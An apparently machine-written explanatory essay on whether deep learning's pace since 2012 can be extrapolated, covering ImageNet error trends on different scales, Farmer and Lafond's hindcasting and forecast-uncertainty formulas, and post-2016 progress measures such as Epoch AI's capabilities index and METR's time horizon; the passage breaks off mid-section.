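# Can the pace of deep learning since 2012 be extrapolated, and what would a slowdown do to research investment?

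## What did deep learning achieve from 2012 to 2016, and what was predicted from it?

Deep learning is a form of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It uses neural networks with many layers. The basic idea is decades old, but it had few followers until the autumn of 2012, when a deep network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next four years the approach spread to speech recognition, translation and the board game Go, and it now underlies nearly every prominent AI system. Many people expected progress to continue at the pace of those four years. Others expected the method to reach its limits and research funding to fall as a result.

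### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is in effect one very large formula, arranged as layers of simple units. As the psychologist Gary Marcus described the design in *Deep Learning* (2018), input units represent things such as the pixels of a picture, output units represent the possible answers, and "hidden" layers lie in between. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number, and together these numbers determine which output a given input produces. A network is "deep" if it has many hidden layers. Marcus pointed out that the word describes the architecture and does not imply depth of understanding.

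Training sets the strengths of a network's connections. To train a network to read handwritten digits, a program takes an image of a 2 with the label "2", computes an answer from the current connection strengths, and measures how far that answer is from the label. A procedure called back-propagation then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each strength would have reduced the error, and the program adjusts each one a little in the better direction. After a great many examples, the network correctly identifies most digits, including ones that weren't in its training data, without a programmer describing what any digit looks like.

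Training or running a model takes a great deal of arithmetic, and researchers call the number of operations "compute". The team that won in 2012 trained its network for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, which are good at doing many small calculations at once.

Researchers compare successive systems by scoring them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Because the tasks are fixed, a better score should mean a better system. That assumption holds well for most of this period but fails towards the end.

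### The ImageNet contest

The main benchmark in this period was the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers described the format in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, which included "red fox", "cowboy boot" and more than 120 kinds of dog. The organisers then released more photographs (100,000 in the later contests) without their labels. A program could name up to five categories for each of these test photographs, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the named categories matched the true label. Allowing five guesses makes sense because many photographs show several objects but have only one correct label.

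The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Nobody entered a deep learning system in either year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The only one entered in 2012 came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, and it won with an error of 16.4%. Their network, which had 60 million adjustable numbers, became known as AlexNet. The runner-up used older techniques and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. The organisers had changed some categories between the two years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the older techniques had more or less stopped improving just as deep learning arrived.

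Other teams switched to deep networks almost at once, and by 2014 nearly every entry used them. The winning error had dropped to 6.7% by then, and it fell to 3.6% in 2015. In the last two contests it was 2.99% and 2.25%, according to ImageNet's published results.

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues measured how well people did on the same task. One annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, at roughly one a minute, and got 5.1% wrong. The best program of that year got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% of a smaller sample wrong. The winner of 2015 was therefore ahead of a well-prepared person, but this is weaker evidence about eyesight than it seems, because more than a third of the better annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar dogs, birds, snakes or monkeys, and about another quarter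 came from not remembering that a category was on the list. The program typically failed on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, drawings and plush toys, which people rarely get wrong.

### Speech, translation and Go

Speech recognition had improved for years before deep learning, but progress on ordinary conversation had begun to level off. Deep networks produced another sharp improvement in 2011. By 2016, Microsoft's best system got 6.3% of the words wrong on a standard collection of recorded telephone calls.

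The evidence on translation was more mixed. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and human judges rated the new translations as much better. But the usual automatic score, which counts how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with a human one, showed no clear advance over the best systems of 2008 to 2012. Either the gain was smaller than the judges thought or, as now seems more likely, the score was a poor guide to quality.

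In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go has far more possible positions than chess and had long been difficult for computers. AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than earlier Go programs, so part of the improvement came from DeepMind's willingness to spend more. DeepMind had also trained networks to play Atari video games from the pixels, often at or above the level of human experts. This skill could be brittle. Marcus cited a test by the company Vicarious in which a later DeepMind system failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout after the testers moved the paddle to a different height.

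None of these fields has a series of scores as long and clean as ImageNet's, so people arguing about whether deep learning was slowing by 2016 have relied heavily on that one contest.

### One record, three scales

Russakovsky and colleagues published the winning scores up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) extended them to the last contest. The table shows the same scores in three ways.

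| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Cut relative to previous year | Photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 15 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% | 28 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 17% | 33 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 44 |

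Chance explains very little of the change in error rates, because the test used so many photographs that the margins of uncertainty are narrow. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 2014 winner's error rate between 6.40% and 6.92%, with 99.9% confidence.

The annual gain in accuracy, measured in percentage points, was largest in 2012 and then shrank to less than a point. A graph of these accuracy figures flattens as it nears 100%, but much of that flattening comes from the unit of measurement. A system that gets only 3.6% of the photographs wrong can improve by at most 3.6 points.

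A logarithmic scale removes this constraint, because equal distances on it stand for equal ratios: going from 16% to 8% counts as much as going from 4% to 2%. Between 2012 and 2016 the winning error fell by a factor of about 5.5. That amounts to roughly two and a half halvings in four years, or one every 1.6 years. As a formula, with t for the number of years since 2012:

error(t) ≈ 16.4% × 2^(−t/1.6)

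On this scale the early years of deep learning look like steady progress.

The mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin made this change of view in public. In 2017 she surveyed performance trends across AI and concluded that image recognition was slowing down. She thought accuracy was plausibly following an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Readers objected that accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the underlying progress continues. Constantin agreed, added a correction to the top of her article, and plotted the logarithm of the error for six image benchmarks. Nearly all of them showed improvement over time, some in a clearly straight line. She inferred that additional hardware and data were still bringing roughly constant returns, and that more of both should keep producing steady gains on narrow tasks, at least for a while.

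The one possible exception on her graphs was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best error rate on it halved from about 0.8% to 0.4% in the five years after 1998, then took at least a decade to halve again. So a logarithmic scale can show a slowdown when one occurs.

Progress on ImageNet also slowed at the end of the record. The error halved every 1.6 years on average, but it halved about every 1.4 years from 2012 to 2015, and from 2015 to 2017 it was on course to take nearly three. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the weak result in 2016, since Park and colleagues counted 172 entries that year, against 29 in 2012. Constantin's correction was right about the mathematics, but it does not show that nothing had changed by 2016.

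A third measure of progress is the number of photographs per mistake, the reciprocal of the error rate. The winning program made one mistake in about every 6 photographs in 2012, every 33 in 2016 and every 44 in 2017. The yearly gains tended to grow, so progress on this scale appeared to be speeding up.

Which scale is right depends on what the number is for. A company that pays staff to correct a program's mistakes saves money in proportion to the percentage-point drop in its error rate. But percentage points are a bad measure of how hard the technical advance was. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study AI Impacts published in February 2020, explained that moving from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably easier than halving an error rate from 2% to 1%. This argument does not decide between the logarithm and the reciprocal, and AI Impacts, a project that studies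 the history of technological progress, reported both.

That study aimed to measure how far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012, or about four years of progress at the old rate. One of those years was expected anyway, which leaves a jump of three. The same calculation gives four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal. All three estimates are below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity. AI Impacts acknowledged that the contest had existed for only two years before AlexNet, so the earlier trend is a line through two points. The estimates are best read as showing how much the choice of scale matters.

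### Where the straight line leads

Even on a logarithmic scale, the forecast depends on which years are fitted. A forecaster at the end of 2016 who extended the 1.6-year halving time for another decade would have predicted about six more halvings, and an error of roughly 0.04% in 2026. A year later, using the rate from 2015 to 2017, the same forecaster would have predicted about 0.3% for 2026, seven times as high.

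The lower figure is also below the estimated share of wrong labels in the test. Russakovsky and colleagues examined mistakes in their sample of 1,500 test photographs and found about five with a wrong label, or 0.3%. At that rate, a test of 100,000 photographs would have about 300 wrong labels, but an error of 0.04% allows only 40 misses. A program that recognised every object perfectly would still lose marks on most of the wrong labels. The extended trend falls below 0.3% in 2021, and after that a lower error rate would mainly show that a program had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

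Later checks found a higher rate of label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) identified 2,916 errors, or 6%, in ImageNet's validation set, a separate set of photographs that researchers commonly use for testing. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models, so the bad labels matter more for how much further measured accuracy can improve than for which model is best. For *When does dough become a bagel* (2022), five reviewers examined 676 apparent mistakes by a model whose first guess was correct 89.5% of the time. They decided that the model was right, or the label wrong, in 140 cases. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) also reported overlapping category definitions and duplicate images.

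The contest ended before any of this became pressing. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that year's competition would be the last and turned to open questions in computer vision. A benchmark can stop being informative while the technology it measures keeps improving.

### What people predicted

Some modest forecasts from these years proved accurate. The AlexNet team expected better results simply from faster graphics cards and larger datasets. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that people would soon outperform the best programs only with considerable effort, expertise and time, and the next contest proved them right.

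Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research team and then ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, made a bolder prediction in November 2016. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, he gave business executives a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, removing abusive posts, and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

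The rule describes a type of task but gives no rate of progress, so it is not strictly an extrapolation. It is also hard to refute, because "the near future" has no date. Ng added caveats. He wrote that nearly all recent progress came from systems that turn one kind of input into one simple response. These systems needed enormous numbers of labelled examples. Speech recognition took tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio, and a photo tagger took up to hundreds of thousands of pictures. He saw no clear path yet to higher levels of intelligence. The rule circulated more widely than the caveats, and Ng sounded less guarded a few months later, when he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he had "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI would not transform within several years.

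The most expensive predictions of the period were about self-driving cars, which carmakers and technology companies promised would arrive between 2018 and 2021. Elon Musk of Tesla said in late 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021.

Even on a generous reading, the ImageNet trend gave little support to such dates. An error rate of 3% can win a contest, but a car that misjudged 3% of the pedestrians it met would be useless. Getting from one mistake in 33 to one in a million would take about fifteen halvings of the error rate, or some 24 years at the pace of 2012 to 2016. The one-in-a-million target is arbitrary, and a car has other sensors and sees each pedestrian many times, so this calculation only illustrates the gap between an impressive average and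 the reliability that a dangerous job demands. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told VentureBeat in 2022 that autonomous driving was still unsolved despite huge resources, and that others had underestimated its complexity.

Forecasters also underestimated progress. Hinton admitted in the same article that he had expected neural translation to take "many more years" than it did. In 2017, Constantin saw no sign that deep learning was beating the existing trend in language tasks, and speculated that it might suit sights and sounds better than words and symbols. That was a fair reading of the data she had, but language has since become the field's greatest success.

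Journalists and researchers also often spoke of acceleration in general terms. The New York Times reported "startling gains" in November 2012, and in December 2016 its magazine called the technique "poised to reinvent computing itself". Ten years after AlexNet, Hinton still expected rapid progress to accelerate, and LeCun said it was accelerating "if anything". They seldom specified a measure of progress. For ImageNet between 2012 and 2016, a claim of acceleration is defensible if the measure is the number of photographs classified per mistake, doubtful if it is the logarithm of the error rate, and false if it is the error rate in percentage points. Sceptics, including Marcus, had argued since 2012 that the gains would not extend to reasoning and language.

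### Two questions

The first question is whether, and under what conditions, anyone can extrapolate from those four years, that is, extend the trend on the assumption that whatever produced it continues. The second is how a slowdown would affect research investment, meaning spending on AI researchers, experiments and training, but not on serving customers. The answers matter because AI attracts so much money. By VentureBeat's figures, worldwide funding for AI start-ups rose from $670 million in 2011 to $36 billion in 2020 and $77 billion in 2021.

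People often use "plateau", "lull" and "AI winter" interchangeably, but they mean different things here. A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress despite sustained money, compute and research effort. A slowdown caused by funders leaving does not count as a plateau. A lull is a temporary gap between advances, after which progress returns to its earlier trend or exceeds it. A lull can look exactly like a plateau while it lasts. The weak ImageNet results of 2016 and 2017 would fit either description, and the contest closed before further results could show which it was. An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in AI research. It can follow a plateau, but it can also start during a lull if investors lose patience before the next advance.

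## When can a past rate of progress be extended into the future?

A forecaster who extended deep learning's early pace assumed that the pace was steady enough to project and that four years were enough to measure it. Researchers have tested this kind of forecast on older technologies through hindcasting. They take the trend up to a past date, extend it beyond that date, and compare the result with what happened. Trend forecasts do fairly well in these tests, but they lose precision quickly when they are based on a short record.

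### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. Farmer and Lafond took whatever records they could find, then kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 2% a year for American milk, about 10% for solar panels and about 40% for transistors.

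They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost and μ is the drift. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year progress resumes from the worse position and does not catch up with the old line. Fitting a straight line through all the points assumes instead that the technology will return to the line. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

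To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and extended it at the average rate of the previous m years. That average depends on only two numbers, because everything in between cancels out:

estimated drift = (latest value − value m years earlier) / m

Farmer and Lafond used five yearly changes at a time to make every forecast the data allowed, 6,391 in all, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as their model implied. But the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. The model fitted well once they added a single number for this tendency. They had chosen that number to match the errors, so some agreement was guaranteed, though one number could easily have failed to fit 20 different forecast lengths.

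Some trends did break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. More than about 11 years ahead, technologies seemed to improve a little more slowly than forecast. Even forecasts based on long records were quite uncertain. Using 33 years of solar prices, Farmer and Lafond expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, but still saw a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

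### How far four years of data can reach

For independent shocks, the uncertainty of a forecast has a simple formula. Let σ be the typical size of a yearly shock (its standard deviation), m the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ the number of years ahead:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes is typically off by σ/√m a year, and this error accumulates to τσ/√m over τ years. Squaring that gives the second term's contribution to the variance. The square root of the total variance is the standard error, the typical size of the forecast error.

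For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives:

| Yearly changes in the record | Variance from future shocks | Variance from misjudging the drift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2012 to 2016) | 10σ² | 25σ² | 5.9σ |
| 14 | 10σ² | 7.1σ² | 4.1σ |
| Drift known exactly | 10σ² | 0 | 3.2σ |

In a ten-year forecast based on four yearly changes, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate. One unusually bad year in the record lowers the estimated rate by a quarter of the shock, which lowers the forecast by two and a half times the shock. With fourteen changes, the same bad year would lower the forecast by only 0.7 times the shock. The two sources of uncertainty are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the number of recorded changes m, so error in the estimated rate is the larger source when the forecast covers more years than the record.

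Between 2012 and 2016, the winning error on ImageNet halved 0.61 times a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29 halvings. The central forecast of about 0.04% for 2026 therefore has a standard error of 1.7 halvings. Four yearly changes are too few to measure the standard deviation reliably. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which gives more weight to large misses than the normal distribution does. Four is the smallest number of changes for which their method gives a finite average squared error.

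With that allowance, the 95% range for 2026 runs from about 0.001% to 1.9%. The upper end is only slightly better than the 2017 winner's 2.25%. The data up to 2016 were therefore compatible both with progress almost stopping the following year and with progress far too fast for the test to measure.

Even this range may be too narrow. If ImageNet's yearly changes were as strongly linked to each other as those in Farmer and Lafond's collection, the standard error would rise from 5.9σ to about 7.6σ. They also found that faster-improving technologies had noisier records. Their fitted relationship implies a σ of about 0.5 halvings, rather than 0.29, for a technology improving at ImageNet's pace. The comparison is loose because they studied costs rather than error rates, but it suggests that luck made early progress look steadier than it was.

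### Scale, selection and drivers

The formula applies only if the measure keeps the same meaning throughout. Farmer and Lafond had trouble with this even for ordinary products. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any decade, although rules on pollution and safety have changed what it costs to produce. Television sets have improved so much that prices from two distant years are hardly for the same product.

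If the trend on ImageNet had continued, wrong labels would have dominated the score from about 2021, so the benchmark could have measured progress for perhaps five more years rather than ten. Later benchmarks also became less useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, and the leading models became hard to tell apart.

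Combining many benchmarks into a single scale lets the record continue after any one test stops being informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on its scale. In a small retrospective test, it also finds that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

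Selection is a more serious problem for the 2012 to 2016 record. Suppose ten fields all have the same true rate of progress and the same σ. After four years their measured rates will differ by luck, and the fastest will on average look 0.77σ a year faster than it is. Someone who notices that field because it looks fast, and extends its trend for ten years, will overestimate its progress by 7.7σ on average. This bias is larger than the standard error of 5.9σ, and the formula does not account for it.

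Image recognition attracted attention in this way. Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) found that deep learning had brought clear jumps in image and speech recognition, but not in most other fields with a long enough history to judge. Chess programs had been improving steadily without deep learning, and Giraffe, a deep learning chess engine from 2015, was only about as strong as the best programs of the late 1990s. Scores on a standard question-answering test did not visibly jump when neural networks entered it in 2014, and an older technique held the record for recognising paraphrases.

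Some of image recognition's lead was real, so subtracting the full 7.7σ would overcorrect. But anyone who treated ImageNet's pace as the pace of AI was extrapolating from one of the best cases. The starting year mattered less. Measured from 2010, the error halved every 1.9 years instead of every 1.6.

Farmer and Lafond's test has a mild form of the same problem. They used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped 13 that were not, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster with only the first half of each record could not have known which ones to drop. The results barely changed when Farmer and Lafond removed a random half of the remaining 53, but that check also excluded the 13.

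Finally, a trend can be extended only if whatever produced it continues. Growth in compute produced a large part of the trend in deep learning. Constantin cited figures from the AlphaGo team in which playing strength, measured by the Elo ratings used in chess, grew roughly linearly or more slowly while hardware grew exponentially. Steady progress of this kind requires hardware to keep multiplying. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it increases by a factor of about 250 to 1,300 in four years and one million to 60 million in ten. Nobody in 2016 could have learned from a chart of error rates whether companies would be able, or willing, to pay for that growth.

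### Trend lines against expert judgement

The best argument for extrapolating anyway is that experts, the usual alternative, have a worse record. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments in which 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation.

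Studies of technology support the same conclusion. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The ranges from simple models contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. Experts may also benefit from a particular forecast. Farmer and Lafond point out that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

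These studies don't show that extrapolating trends consistently underestimates or overestimates progress. Both the expert and model forecasts underestimated progress in almost all of the energy technologies, which Meng and colleagues attribute mainly to policies and market forces that changed the whole sector. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts slightly overestimated progress at long horizons. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

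Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but events predicted by experts were more likely to happen. In deep learning, a trend line could suggest when image recognition would reach a given error rate, but it was little help in predicting whether the same methods would work well for language or reasoning.

A new technology also lacks the long record that trend methods need. Cost forecasters sometimes use the records of similar technologies instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much customising it needs, which they can do reliably, rather than estimate its future cost. Forecasters then apply the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with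 actual costs. In 2016, deep learning had no obviously similar technologies to use in this way, and the two ImageNet scores from before AlexNet were too few to help.

### A model with no ceiling and no cause

The most serious objection to extrapolation is that the random walk has constant drift, so the expected error rate keeps halving forever. Other models have a ceiling, such as the S-curves in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which predict a plateau soon unless another breakthrough arrives. The formula for the forecast error doesn't account for the possibility of such a ceiling, because it assumes that the random walk is the right model.

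Assumptions about how experience spreads between countries and designs can affect a projection as much as the data do. *The structure of technological learning* examines the cost of electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Several reasonable ways of modelling this spread gave substantially different projections, even with the same assumed rate of learning.

The model also forecasts from the passage of time alone and includes no cause of progress. The obvious improvement is to use something that might drive progress, such as the total number of units manufactured so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that adding production improved the forecasts only slightly. A time trend and a production trend give nearly the same forecast whenever production grows at a steady percentage rate, as it often does,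 so this result doesn't show that causes hardly matter.

Suppose each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, and production doubles every two years. Costs then fall by 20% every two years, and a forecaster who knows nothing about production can predict them by extending the trend. If production later takes four years to double, costs will fall half as fast, and the same forecaster will be wrong. The good record of time trends is therefore evidence about periods when inputs kept growing. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when inputs stop growing, which is the case that matters most for a plateau in deep learning.

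People's expectations can help sustain a trend. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a planning target for the semiconductor industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it more or less self-fulfilling, since every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to that pace. Such a trend can last longer than the engineering alone would suggest, as long as companies can still afford to keep up with it.

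### Current practice

Sarma and colleagues reviewed how forecasters estimate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Trend extrapolation is one of the main methods, alongside surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. The research groups Epoch AI and METR track several trends at once, including training compute, benchmark scores and the efficiency of algorithms. Forecasters can be more confident when these trends agree and less so when they diverge.

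METR also measures time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A short forecast from six years of data is much better supported than a long one from four. With six yearly changes, the standard error two years ahead is only 1.6σ, if the conditions hold. But METR introduced the measure in 2025, after most of the period it covers, so selection remains a risk.

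Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as high, of scaling laws (the regular improvements in performance that come with more compute and data) as medium, and of predictions of specific dates as low. These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI. They also warn that extrapolation assumes trends will continue and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios and to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own.

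## Did progress after 2016 keep to the early pace?

Progress after 2016 was fast, and on the two measures that cover the most recent years it sped up around 2024. It can't be compared exactly with the pace of 2012 to 2016, because the earlier and later measures don't overlap in time or share a unit. The ImageNet contest, which tested image recognition, ended in 2017. The later measures begin in 2019 and late 2021 and test different abilities, such as repairing software.

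### From images to language to agents

Image recognition kept getting better after the contest ended, but the benchmark had faulty labels and less and less room to show improvement. The larger gains came in language.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that handles long passages of text well. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Such a model learns to predict the next word in a text, and with enough training it can also answer questions, translate and write programs. OpenAI followed GPT-2 with GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Attention then moved to agents, which are language models that have access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and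 take many steps towards a goal on their own.

A forecaster who extrapolated from the ImageNet record in 2016 would have correctly expected rapid progress but been wrong about where most of it would happen.

Every change of subject required new benchmarks, and these soon stopped separating the leading models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. A recent case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on its top tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, but its successor Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September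 2026) reported 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The error rate on the top tier of FrontierMath halved more than five times in 14 months, whereas the error rate on ImageNet halved two and a half times in the four years to 2016. But this comparison overstates the recent models' progress. When a test's questions are all about equally hard, a modest gain in ability can turn most of the answers from wrong to right and sharply reduce the error rate.

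### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI estimates it from many benchmarks, so that it can compare models from years too far apart to share a useful test. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. For each model and benchmark, the formula is:

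expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%.

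The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and a later model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test links the two models, and a chain of such links can connect the language models of 2021 with today's. The scale has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

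These are some of the models that set a new top score when they came out, with the margins of uncertainty that Epoch AI publishes:

| Release | Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 89–116 |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 117–130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
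| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 152–158 |

Epoch AI found that the top score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The end points in the table give similar rates. The score rose 18 points in the 28 months to April 2024, or 8 a year, and 27 points in the next 19 months, or 17 a year. The earlier rate is much less certain than the later one. It is only 4 points a year if measured from GPT-3.5 instead of GLaM, and the ranges for these older models are wide.

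Progress within the slower period was also very uneven. The top score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, and then by 15 in the next eight months. Had the index existed in early 2024, it would have given good grounds for reporting a plateau, but the later gains would have shown that the slowdown was temporary. For 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the rate of progress at that one company at roughly twice the earlier rate.

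### Eight curves and four measures

People who look for a change of pace in noisy data can usually find one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested which of eight curves best predicted results that had not been used to fit it. It applied the curves to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs that learn to classify unusual data.

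| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Broken line | A line with at most one bend | One change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
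| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

The test works like the hindcasts for older technologies. For ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. They then added the next data point, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the record. They judged each curve mainly by its typical error over the six months after each cutoff. This procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, penalises a flexible curve that fits old data closely but forecasts badly.

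A burst of small releases can look like fast progress, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One version used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in daily values along a line between successive record holders. The researchers also left out parts of the data in turn to see whether a different curve would fit best.

ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and they diverge widely when extended a few years, so the study gives good evidence that the pace changed but much weaker evidence of the new pace.

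The choice of curves also limited what the study could find. Most of them allowed only a constant or rising pace. The two separate lines and the broken line could have shown a slowdown, but none of the curves had an upper limit.

On WeirdML, the single straight line fit best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The record may also be too short to show a bend, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

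The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### The length of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, which people outside the field can picture. It does not include the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

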